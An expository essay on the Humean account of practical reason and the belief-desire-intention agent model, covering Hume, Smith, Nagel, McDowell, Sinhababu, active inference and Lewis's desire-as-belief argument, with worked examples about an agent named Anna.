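# Belief-desire-intention agents and the Humean account of practical reason

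## Practical reason, the Humean account and the belief-desire-intention model

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, rather than about what is true. The Scottish philosopher David Hume claimed in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but cannot by itself move them to act. Philosophers still dispute this claim, and the views that grew out of it are called the Humean account of practical reason.

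The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model dates from the 1980s. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to describe an agent, whether a person or a program, by what the agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed itself to doing. The model partly resembles Hume's psychology, since both include desires, but the two address different questions. Hume asked whether reasoning could move someone who had no prior desire. The BDI model came out of the question of whether beliefs and desires are enough to explain how an agent with limited time gets anything done.

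### Reasoning about action and reasoning about fact

Someone who asks whether the library is open on Mondays weighs evidence and forms a belief, while someone who asks whether to go to the library weighs the reasons for and against going and, if all goes well, forms an intention. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is arguably a better way to distinguish theoretical from practical reasoning than the older contrast between reasoning about facts and reasoning about norms, because what one ought to believe is also a normative question.

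Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow conception, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and any change of intention that follows is not part of the reasoning. On a broader conception, it ends in the intention itself, and on the broadest, which many associate with Aristotle, it ends in the action. The choice matters for Hume's claim because, on the narrow conception, a person can finish reasoning about what to do without settling what she will do. She may even judge that she ought to get back to work, yet keep reading a mystery novel for another hour. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what it is best to do.

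### The states, in one example

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent who decides to read a certain book today and must then work out how to get it. With a few details added, this example can introduce all the vocabulary.

Anna believes that the town library has a copy of a certain novel and closes at six. A belief is a state that represents how the agent takes the world to be. She also wants to read the novel, and this desire is a state that inclines her towards an outcome. Desires can conflict without any fault in the person who has them, as when Anna would also like to spend the whole day at the pool and cannot do both. Her desire to read the novel is final, because she wants to read it for its own sake. If she also wants to reach the library before six, that desire is instrumental, because she wants to get there as a means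 to something else she desires.

A goal is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue, and an agent's goals must be jointly consistent. Anna can desire both the novel and the whole day at the pool, but she cannot have both as goals for today. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, add that the agent must believe the goal is achievable. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) first allow desires to be mutually incompatible, but the logic they give later requires desires to be consistent. "Desire" in that logic therefore means roughly what "goal" means here.

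Anna now decides to read the novel today. She has formed an intention, a commitment to act or to bring something about, which resists reconsideration and guides further reasoning. She reached it through deliberation, which means weighing options, here the novel and the pool, and choosing which to commit to. She then turns to means-end reasoning, working out how to achieve what she already intends, such as whether to borrow the book or buy it. She no longer has to compare everything she might do with her day, and she can set aside options that would keep her from the book. If she hears that the library has flooded, she may engage in reconsideration, reopening the question she had settled.

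Anna now has an adopted plan, a structure of intentions to which she has committed herself. Such plans are usually incomplete, and she may have settled on the bookshop without having thought about her route or which credit card to use. A plan recipe is a known way of achieving something, whether or not the agent has adopted it. For example, Anna knows how to order books by post but has no intention of doing so. Bratman and colleagues call the store of these recipes the plan library, and they suggest that one might treat its contents as the agent's beliefs about which actions bring about which effects under which conditions.

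Beliefs differ from desires and intentions in what the agent should do about a mismatch with the world. If Anna finds that the library closes at five, contrary to what she believed, she should change her belief. If she notices at noon that she has not yet gone there, she should keep her intention and go. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In computer science, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, similarly distinguish information attitudes, such as belief, from pro-attitudes, which guide action and include both desire and intention. Hume's claims concern the distinction between beliefs and pro-attitudes. The distinctive idea of the BDI model is to also distinguish desire from intention.

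Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is useful when the system is too complicated to predict from its mechanism. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that almost anything can be described this way, and they repeat Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch that "believes" people want current and so transmits it. That description is consistent but useless, because everyone already understands the switch well enough without it. BDI programs give a second, more concrete reason to use these terms, since their designers build in separate records for each kind of state. In the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995, the beliefs could be a database of wind and runway conditions. The desires were objectives such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting as many aircraft as possible through the runway, which might not all be achievable together.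 The intentions were the course of action the system had currently chosen.

### Hume's argument

Hume argued against the view that moral life is a contest in which reason ought to defeat passion, his word for both desires and emotions. Mattey traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a commentary named after Hume's section. Hume's more immediate opponents were the British rationalists Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke held that reason grasps moral facts and is the direct source of moral obligation, according to Mason's *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (2005).

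Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and affects what people do only when they have some use for the answer. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Probable reasoning discovers causes and effects, but people take no interest in a causal connection if they care about neither the cause nor the effect. In both cases reasoning directs an impulse it did not produce, which Hume traces to the prospect of pleasure or pain. He then infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

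Hume also argues that a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason because, unlike a belief, it is not a copy of anything and so cannot be a bad copy. He even claims that his anger no more refers to anything than his being over five feet tall does. This is hard to accept, because people are angry about things and Anna's desire is a desire to read a particular novel. The point about direction of fit supports the same conclusion without this claim, since a desire can be about an outcome without representing that outcome as already the case.

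Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that in fact tastes bad, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not work. Once the person sees the mistake, the longing stops or the means lose their appeal. Even in these cases, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgement and not the passion. He thinks no other passion is contrary to reason, even that of someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. He suggests that when people feel reason restraining a passion, another passion is restraining it. Some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning.

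Christine Korsgaard, as Mason reports her, objects to the argument's first premise, that all reasoning concerns either relations of ideas or matters of cause and effect. This premise excludes in advance any principles of reason that bear directly on conduct. A rationalist who believes in such principles will reject it, and Hume gives no separate defence of it. His own account also leaves a problem unresolved, because if the prospect of pleasure gives rise to a desire, then a belief about what will be pleasant seems able to start one. He can answer that the belief would have no effect on a creature indifferent to pleasure, but then the disagreement is about whether susceptibility to pleasure counts as a desire the person already had.

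### Four theses with one name

Mason warns that philosophers use "Humean" for some quite distinct views of practical reason. At least four need separating.

1. Reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new motive.
2. Every intentional action needs a desire as well as a belief, and the two are distinct states. This is the Humean theory of motivation.
3. What an agent has reason to do depends on its desires. This is the Humean theory of reasons.
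4. Final desires cannot be rational or irrational.

The first and the last are plainly in Hume's section. The theory of motivation is a fair extension of his remarks on what passions are. The theory of reasons is not there, since he writes about what causes action and what reason can oppose, and never claims that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it. Its modern form owes more to Bernard Williams, who held that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some element of her existing motivations. Everyday cases support this view. If one person likes dancing and another detests it, only the first seems to have a reason to go to the dance. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter observe, such cases do not show that every reason depends on a desire.

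One can hold the theory of motivation and still think that reasoning can produce new motives. Suppose a woman who has never cared about strangers realizes that her car is blocking an ambulance, concludes that she ought to move it, and therefore comes to want to. Her action still involves a belief and a desire, but the desire came from reasoning. A defender of the first thesis will reply that she must have had some relevant desire all along. One can also keep the first thesis and give up the theory of motivation. Perhaps a kindly brought-up child who sees that a friend is hurt is in a single state that is both a belief and a motive, and that comes from upbringing rather than reasoning.

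Michael Smith is the standard example of a philosopher who accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects the Humean theory of reasons. He holds that nobody acts without a desire, but that a person has reason to do what she would desire to do if she were fully rational, whatever she desires now. He expects fully rational people to agree in what they would want. So a man set on driving home drunk, with no conflicting desire, can have a reason to leave the car where it is, though he will not do so unless he comes to want to.

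Others hold that reasons depend on desires but still allow criticism of final desires. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a holistic approach on which one may criticise a desire, but only on the basis of the agent's other desires. For example, a man's desire for leisure might have to give way because satisfying it would wreck the career he cares about more.

Hume himself may have exempted final desires from rational criticism without accepting the Humean theory of reasons. Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram all read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. On Korsgaard's reading, as Mason sets it out, the only necessity Hume recognises is causal. Wanting an end may cause a person to take the means, but nothing makes it rationally necessary for her to take them. If that is right, Hume did not even think that reason requires people to pursue what they want efficiently, the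 one requirement popular accounts usually attribute to him.

### From Bratman's book to BDI systems

BDI systems grew out of *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in which the philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as elements of partial plans that serve as inputs to further reasoning. A year later, Bratman worked with Israel and Pollack, artificial intelligence researchers at the research institute SRI International, to turn the idea into a design for an agent that cannot compute indefinitely while the world changes around it. In 1991, Rao and Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, supplied a logic in which intention has equal standing with belief and goal. Their 1995 paper connected the theory to a practical program and to OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Wooldridge's *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000) is a book-length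 introduction that presents a series of increasingly refined agent designs and his own logic, LORA.

This line opposes the view, which Rao and Georgeff attribute to most philosophical theories of the time, that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. On one simple version, Anna's intention to read the novel today is just her strongest desire together with her belief that she will act on it. Bratman denies this, arguing that intentions have their own role in later reasoning. He therefore rejects the claim that beliefs and desires are *sufficient* to account for what an agent does, whereas the Humean theory of motivation claims that they are *necessary*. Someone can consistently hold both that no one acts without a desire and that an agent with beliefs and desires but no intentions would be unable to organise its day.

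Adding intentions also leaves Hume's claim about reason untouched, because it doesn't settle where intentions come from. Bratman and colleagues suppose that an agent first adopted a given plan as a way of satisfying some desire, which any Humean would welcome. But a rationalist could replace that desire with a judgement about what is worth doing and leave the rest of the design unchanged. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in lecture slides on programming agents, quote a definition from Bratman on which the considerations in practical reasoning come from what the agent believes and what it "desires/values/cares about". The slashes leave open whether valuing something is a way of desiring it, as Humeans hold and many of their opponents deny.

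The programs do not settle the matter either. Rao and Georgeff wrote in 1995 that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires and can choose only what to do with its intentions. They made this Humean-sounding claim to explain why commitment attaches to intentions, and they did not argue that reasoning could never change what an agent wants.

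## Whether a belief can motivate without a separate desire

Suppose Anna learns that her neighbour has run out of heart medicine, and she goes to the pharmacy for him. A Humean explains this by her belief that he needs the medicine and a separate desire, perhaps that he should stay well. An opponent thinks the belief alone could have motivated her. Her behaviour doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect her to go and both can say she wanted to. They disagree about whether the desire was already there, and whether it is a different state from her belief that he needs the medicine.

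### Hume's argument from representation

Hume argues that a passion cannot conflict with reason because a passion is not a copy of anything. Many readers take this to mean that passions contain no ideas, in which case anger would not be about anything. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) disputes this reading because Hume never says that passions lack ideas to supply their objects. On a milder reading, Anna's desire that her neighbour stay well is about him but does not represent him as being well, so the desire would not be false if he fell ill.

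Even on the milder reading, the argument concerns contradiction, which is a relation between the contents of two states. To produce something is to cause it, and a belief can cause many things that it could neither contradict nor confirm. For example, a man who believes he has insulted his host may blush, though a blush is neither true nor false. So reason might be able to produce a passion even if it cannot contradict one.

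A Humean can narrow the claim. Reasoning reaches its conclusions by finding support for them, rather than by causing them as embarrassment causes a blush, and perhaps only something that could be true can be supported in this way. But Hume's own example of the fruit doesn't fit this account, since he says his longing yields to reason once he learns that the fruit tastes bad. If a change of belief can remove a passion without contradicting it, the Humean needs another explanation of why reasoning could never create one.

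Hume's argument that reason alone cannot motivate relies on his claim that reasoning about causes and effects only directs an impulse it did not produce. He later offers, as confirmation, the argument that a passion cannot contradict reason because it is not a copy of anything. His inference that reason cannot restrain a passion assumes that anything able to restrain a passion could also move the will by itself. This isn't obvious, since friction can slow a sliding box but could not have started it moving. His case therefore depends on the claim that people must already care about something before reasoning can affect what they do, which is close to what his opponents deny. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, concludes that Hume did not establish the Humean theory of motivation.

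### Smith's argument from goals

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) gives the best-known modern argument for the theory. The argument has three premises and does not depend on Hume's view that passions represent nothing. It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acted, not normative reasons, which would justify the action.

1. Acting for a reason involves having a goal.
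2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. A state that the world is supposed to fit is a desire.

It follows that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. Here "goal" has its everyday sense of something a person aims at. If it meant a desire selected for pursuit, as it does in the BDI model, the first premise would already contain the conclusion.

Sabine Döring has challenged Humeans with actions that seem to have no further aim, such as kicking a table in anger. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, replies that anger includes a desire to act violently, and that kicking the table is a way of doing this rather than a means to some later result. If he is right, the person does have a goal, which the kick itself fulfills.

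Smith (1988) argues in *Reason and Desire* that a belief could not serve as a goal because it has the wrong direction of fit.

The third premise, which identifies states that the world is supposed to fit with desires, is more problematic. Philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* notes. In Donald Davidson's influential account of action, every reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude". *Reasons for Action* (Esterhazy 2013) points out that Davidson used this term broadly, to include moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions. If a moral view counts as a desire, an opponent of Hume can agree that nobody acts without a desire.

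If "desire" is used this broadly, the third premise is true by definition, and the argument shows that every action needs a state the world is supposed to fit, but not that this state is never also a belief. To show that, Smith has to establish that no single state can have both directions of fit. In his reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit praised Smith for clarifying the debate but denied that Smith had identified its central issue or given arguments that would settle it.

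### Attempts to define direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might contain exactly the same words. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's record says butter, the mistake is in the record.

"Mistake" and "supposed to" are words about what ought to happen, and Smith wanted a definition in terms of what does happen. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote his definition from *The Moral Problem* (1994). A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to last through such a perception, and it disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. So if Anna sees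 that her neighbour's medicine bottle is empty, she will stop believing that he has his medicine, but her desire that he have it will last and lead her to go to the pharmacy.

Sobel and Copp ask what the perception in this definition could be. If perceiving that not-*p* includes believing that not-*p*, the definition uses belief to explain belief. Smith avoids this circularity by speaking of a perception "with the content that not p", which a person can have while thinking it an illusion. But the definition then gives the wrong result for an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road, because the driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could add that the person must take the perception as evidence, but taking something as evidence is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular again.

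Some beliefs also survive appearances that the believer admits are against them. Fred sees storm clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but is still sure that it won't rain. No appearance could shake Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Some desires do not last when they should. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start to lose, and then supports another team. She does want them to win while she supports them, but seeing them lose ends that desire. Smith had suggested that the lottery tickets a person is willing to buy can reveal some awkward desires. This does not help with Sue, because she wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, and nobody can award that as a prize.

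Replacing the perception with any state that has the content not-*p* does not help either. As Sobel and Copp observe, a new desire not to visit Paris tends to displace an intention to visit it, though an intention is not a belief. Contentment with never having seen Paris tends to displace the desire to see it. People have more than two kinds of mental state, and these displace one another in more ways than a two-outcome test can sort.

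Other philosophers return to the idea that a belief ought to change when it does not match the world, whereas a desire need not. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a reading of this kind after raising problems for Smith's analysis and for a rival one by Lloyd Humberstone. Sobel and Copp object that the normative reading gets the explanation backwards. They argue that evidence bears on a belief because believing something is taking it to be true, so the norm depends on a prior difference between belief and desire. The normative reading would also create a problem for Smith, because if "supposed to fit" only describes how a person ought to respond to a mismatch, it does not yet show which states cause her to act.

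These objections damage the definition of direction of fit more than the distinction between beliefs and desires. Sobel and Copp allow that the two may still differ in what they do, if we consider many differences together, including the inferences each takes part in. But Smith needed direction of fit to prove that a belief could never embody a goal. Without a working definition, direction of fit is only a suggestive metaphor and can't supply that proof.

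### Nagel's motivated desires and McDowell's virtuous agent

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action but denied that the desire always comes first. Suppose Anna believes that she will have a bad toothache tomorrow, when the pharmacy is closed, and buys painkillers today, although nothing hurts yet. She presumably wants to be free of pain tomorrow, but Nagel would call this a motivated desire, one she arrived at by deliberating. She has it because she saw that the pain would be hers and that she would have a reason to be rid of it. On Nagel's view, saying that she wanted to prevent the pain adds only that she was moved to act.

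A Humean would instead say that Anna already had a standing aversion to pain, including future pain. This explains the purchase equally well, but it seems to make her foresight depend on a desire she merely happens to have. A person who knew she would be in agony tomorrow but was indifferent to preventing it would then lack a desire without making a mistake, though most people would think she was making one. A Humean about motivation can accept that she is irrational, because the theory is about what causes action, not what reasons people have. The toothache example therefore does not refute the theory, but it does show why someone might want a different one.

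Smith's other answer compares the case with ordinary inference. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, comes to believe that *q*, but the first two beliefs are not her motives for believing it. Beliefs are motivated in cases such as wishful thinking, where a person believes what she would like to be true. In the same way, a belief might give a rational person a new desire without being her motive for having it. Smith insists that this distinction is not just verbal, because explaining something by a motive means explaining it by a purpose, and a belief does not supply one. Even so, he leaves open that Anna's desire to avoid tomorrow's pain came from a belief alone, which is most of what Nagel wanted to show.

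John McDowell, in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), argued that a virtuous person sees a situation in a way that others do not, and that seeing it this way is enough to explain what she does. If Anna is kind, she sees her elderly neighbour's need for medicine as calling for help, without first noting it as a neutral fact and then consulting her wishes. Her plan to spend the afternoon at the pool no longer strikes her as any reason to stay away. A Humean will object that a callous visitor could believe everything Anna believes and do nothing. McDowell denies that the visitor shares her view of the situation, because the visitor knows that the neighbour needs medicine but does not appreciate what that means.

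On one version of this view, Anna is in a single state that both represents the situation and motivates her, which philosophers call a besire. Smith's definition excludes besires only if their two sides have the same content, since no state can tend both to lapse and to persist in response to the same perception. Anna's besire would represent that her neighbour needs help, and would dispose her to make sure he gets it. If she finds that he had a spare bottle all along, the whole state can lapse, and if she finds him still without medicine, the whole state can persist. Neither discovery makes the state tend both to lapse and to persist. David Lewis used decision theory to try to refute a narrower proposal, that a desire is simply a belief about what is good.

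Some followers of Anscombe think an intention is a belief about what one is doing that also moves one to do it. They use this to explain how Anna knows that she is going to the pharmacy without having to watch herself do it. Sinhababu thinks desire can explain the same knowledge, because people pay attention to whatever they connect with what they want. Anna therefore attends to her own walking and easily learns that she is doing it.

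The usual Humean reply to besires is that one component can exist without the other. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, points out that two people with the same beliefs may act very differently if their desires differ. Something similar seems to happen within one person. If Anna were depressed, she might still say that her neighbour needs his medicine and tell her sister to fetch it, yet feel no inclination to go herself. McDowell could answer that her appreciation of his need has faded too. But if everything she says and infers about him is unchanged, the only sign of this fading is that she stays at home. McDowell would then have made motivation part of holding the belief, which is no better than calling every motive a desire. Still, the depression shows only that a belief and a motive *can* exist apart, not that they were two states while she was well, since a single state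 can split into two.

### Sinhababu's theory of motivation

Smith counts as a Humean because he thinks every action needs a desire, but he also thinks beliefs can create desires. On his view, a person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational can come to want it because of that belief. Sinhababu regards this as conceding Hume's position to the Kantians, because reason could then create and remove desires, whereas Hume held that reason is their slave.

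Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, therefore proposes a stronger theory with two parts. First, action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. Second, reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from a desire. Suppose Anna wants her neighbour to stay well and believes that fetching his medicine would make this more likely. She will come to want to fetch it. If she then learns that his daughter has brought some, reasoning will remove this new desire. But according to this theory, she cannot reason from beliefs alone to wanting him to be well.

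Whether reasoning can produce a desire from beliefs alone matters in ethics. Suppose a moral judgement must be a belief that can motivate people without help from any other mental state. If no belief can do this, either directly or by producing a desire through reasoning, then nobody has ever made a moral judgement. Smith avoids this conclusion by holding that moral beliefs can produce desires. Sinhababu denies that reasoning from beliefs alone can produce a desire, and rejects the claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves. He thinks they usually arise from feelings such as guilt and horror, and that the dispositions behind those feelings provide most of the motivation.

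Sinhababu thinks the Humean theory is true of human beings but might be false of other possible agents, whereas Smith tries to prove it from the concept of action. On Sinhababu's account, a desire motivates action and also causes pleasure when its object comes to seem more likely and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely. It draws attention to things that the person associates with its object, and vivid images of the object strengthen it. Hungry people, for example, walk towards food, but they also notice it, daydream about it and feel disappointed when dinner is cancelled. If people regularly acted without any of these effects, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

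The sense of obligation looks like a case of this sort. A teacher who has promised to return essays tomorrow turns down a party to grade them, and he might well say he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. John Searle thinks Humeans blur this difference. Sinhababu answers that the teacher acts from an aversion to breaking his promise. Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, whereas aversions bring relief or anxiety, and the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes the teacher anxious. Everyone already needs aversions to explain why a person surrounded by bees gets up and moves. The Humean can also use them to explain obligation, while the opponent has to add another kind of motive.

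A more reliable teacher might never seriously consider the party and might feel very little as he grades. Sinhababu attributes this calm to a lack of vivid images, since "breaking an obligation" is an abstract idea and such a person hardly imagines doing it. He compares the teacher to someone who turns down $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window. That person has a very strong aversion to dying but does not feel that aversion, because the offer is not worth picturing. The comparison is good, but it makes the theory harder to test, because strong feeling counts as evidence of a desire while the absence of feeling counts for little against one.

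The same difficulty affects Sinhababu's reply to Stephen Darwall. Darwall described a woman, Roberta, who learns of other people's suffering, reacts with shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help. He takes the desire to come from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu replies that the dismay is evidence that she was averse to suffering all along. But the dismay is evidence only that she is averse to suffering when she feels it, and she would feel the same dismay if learning about the suffering had just given her the aversion. Telling the two accounts apart would require some sign of the aversion from before she heard the news, such as discomfort at fictional suffering. Without that, the Humean has to appeal to simplicity, and it is not clear which account is simpler. The Humean needs fewer kinds of mental process but has to suppose that Roberta had a desire she had never shown.

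King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks how a desire and a belief combine to produce a new desire. According to Sinhababu, the desire directs attention to the belief, and the two then combine. King compares this to explaining magnets by saying that they snap together when they get close enough, which may be true but doesn't explain why magnets do this and eggs do not. She also asks which mental changes count as reasoning. If the sight of a bus makes someone crave a cookie, no reasoning has taken place. Sinhababu admits that he has no general account of what separates reasoning from other mental processes. Without one, a Humean who claims that reasoning makes new desires only from old ones could always respond to a desire that came from a belief by saying that it did not come from reasoning. To make the claim testable, he would have to say beforehand what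 reasoning is.

### Beliefs and preferences in active inference

Active inference, a family of models from theoretical neurobiology, gives an unusual test of the distinction, because it expresses what an agent believes and what it prefers in the same form, as probabilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents of this kind. The agent cannot observe the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states and updates it with each observation. These are its beliefs. Its preferences are another distribution, over the observations it might receive, in which better outcomes have higher probabilities. It chooses the policy, or course of action, with the lowest expected free energy. In a common form this is

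$$G(\pi) = -\sum_o q(o \mid \pi)\,\ln \tilde{p}(o) \;-\; I(\pi)$$

Here $q(o \mid \pi)$ is the agent's predicted probability of observation $o$ if it follows policy $\pi$, $\tilde{p}(o)$ is the probability that its preferences assign to $o$, and $I(\pi)$ is the information it expects to gain. When every policy is equally informative, the agent maximises expected utility, with $\ln \tilde{p}(o)$ as the utility.

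Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze in which the agent may find cheese or receive a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its preferences assign 0.9 to cheese and 0.1 to shock, and that it believes the left arm has an 80% chance of cheese and the right arm 20%. If we ignore information gain, $G$ is about 0.54 for going left and 1.86 for going right, so the agent goes left. If it learns that the cheese is on the right, it changes its forecasts and goes right, but its preferences stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The 0.9 is not a prediction in the ordinary sense, since the agent assigns it to cheese even while forecasting a shock in one arm.

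Wilson and colleagues report that some researchers take predictive models to contain only expectations, while others argue that explaining behaviour requires states that work like desires. They think beliefs and desires are still distinct, because an agent can believe that it is in one situation while preferring an outcome it has not reached. This seems right for the model they describe. Two different quantities can share a unit, as a shopper's bank balance and the price of a coat are both in pounds. Beliefs and preferences differ in how they respond to evidence, and in the maze only the beliefs change with it.

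However, that difference depends on how the modeller sets up the model. The modeller could also let observations revise the preferences, which is consistent with the mathematics of probability. An agent that kept receiving shocks would then come to prefer them, rather as Sue's loyalty follows the results, and much of the difference would disappear.

The same is true of BDI programs. The air-traffic system OASIS could hold wind conditions in one place and landing objectives in another because its designers found this convenient. They could have put both in a single table and marked each entry as something to keep accurate or something to bring about. For a small enough task, they could have written a list that pairs each situation with an action and has no entries for beliefs or desires. Separate stores show that an agent built this way can work, but they are no evidence that people are built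 this way, which has to come from studying people. Sinhababu cites more relevant evidence, Timothy Schroeder's work on the brain structures behind the motivating and pleasurable effects of desire. To answer Nagel and McDowell, though, that work would also have to show that a belief cannot activate those structures unless the person already wants something.

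## Lewis's argument that desires are not beliefs about what is good

David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, has an anti-Humean describe a case in which your philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a fair-minded colleague, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your feelings, because you believe that hiring Meane would be best overall. The anti-Humean thinks that a belief about what is good has moved you against your desire.

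Lewis answers that desires can be cold as well as warm. Your desire to work with Neiss is warm because the prospect pleases you, while your desire to hire the best candidate is cold but can still move you. An opponent could accept this but say that the cold desire is just your belief that hiring the best candidate would be good. Lewis uses decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to argue against this.

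### The proposal in numbers

Belief and desire both come in degrees. Let $P(A)$ be how probable an agent thinks it is that $A$ is true, from 0 to 1, and let $V(A)$ be how much she wants $A$ to be true. Write $A^\circ$ for "$A$ is good". Lewis's target was the proposal that, for any rational agent,

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

So if Anna is 70% sure that it would be good for her town to build a second pool, she wants the pool to degree 0.7. Lewis simplified by treating everything as either good or not good, and by putting $V$ on a scale from 0 to 1. He did not say what goodness is, so readers can supply their own account.

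$V$ is an expected value, an average over the different ways $A$ could turn out, weighted by their conditional probabilities. The probability of $B$ given $A$, written $P(B \mid A)$, is how likely $B$ is assuming $A$ is true, and it equals $P(A \text{ and } B)$ divided by $P(A)$. Suppose Anna thinks she has a 50% chance of reaching the library before it closes, and a 40% chance of both reaching it and finding her novel there. Given that she reaches the library, the probability that she finds the novel is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If getting there is worth 1 with the novel and 0 without it, the value of getting there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

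Conditional probabilities also describe learning. When a rational agent learns that $A$ is true, and nothing else, her new probability for $B$ is her old $P(B \mid A)$. Decision theorists call this conditionalization.

### The contradiction

The simplest version of the argument comes from Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996.

1. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how much a rational agent values $A$.
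2. The proposal holds both before and after she learns it. Before, $V(A) = P(A^\circ)$. Afterwards, $V(A) = P(A^\circ \mid A)$.
3. Therefore $P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$. In other words, whether $A$ is true must have no bearing, for her, on whether $A$ is good.
4. This independence has to survive anything she might learn, and it does not.

Suppose Anna thinks there is an even chance that the town will build the pool and an even chance that the pool would be good, and she sees no connection between the two. A councillor who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one is. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely.

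| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Town builds the pool, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Town builds the pool, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No pool, though it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No pool, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the pool would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But the probability that it would be good *given that the town builds it* is still 1/2, because the councillor's hint did not change the relative probabilities of the first two rows. According to the proposal, Anna now wants the pool to degree 2/3. If she then learned that the town would build it, she would want it only to degree 1/2, which contradicts step 1. Anna has not reasoned badly. The same can happen to any agent who is unsure whether $A$ is true and whether it is good, and who thinks both might be false.

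Lewis argued for step 1 as follows. The value of $A$ is an average over the fully detailed ways in which $A$ could be true, and learning $A$ does not change the weights, since they are already conditional on $A$. So the average could change only if the value of one of these fully detailed cases changed. Lewis thought this impossible, because a case described in full includes the facts about what is good in it. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to be in agony forever. He said he had to value this case highly, although he was almost certain it was not actual.

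### What the theorem rules out

Lewis showed that no fixed proposition $A^\circ$ can have a probability equal to the value of $A$ in every rational state of mind, if learning works by conditionalization and does not change the value of $A$. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the probability and the value can differ greatly, so requiring only near-equality or proportionality also fails.

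The theorem does not apply to Nagel's claim that deliberation can give someone a new desire, or to Smith's claim that a belief about what one would want if fully rational can do so. Neither claim requires the strength of the desire to equal a probability. The theorem also does not apply to McDowell's account of the virtuous person, since McDowell gives no equation for how strongly her view of a situation moves her. Lewis claimed only to defend Hume against "one sort of opponent".

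It isn't clear that the proposal is anti-Humean. Hájek and Pettit think it is, because they take Hume to deny that rationality ever requires a desire to accompany a belief. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016). They read the equation as a requirement that rational people keep two separate states matched, and they quote Smith's remark that Humeans can accept such requirements. A subjectivist could also read "$A$ is good" as "$A$ would satisfy my considered desires", though Lewis's argument, if it works, refutes that version too.

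### Making the belief conditional

The councillor's hint made the pool more likely to be good only by ruling out a case in which the town does not build it. That seems irrelevant to how much Anna should want the town to go ahead. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, therefore matched desire with a conditional belief:

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ \mid A)$$

On this version, Anna wants the pool to degree 1/2 before the hint, after it, and after learning that the town will build. This removes the contradiction, but the strength of her desire no longer matches how sure she is that the pool would be good, which is now 2/3.

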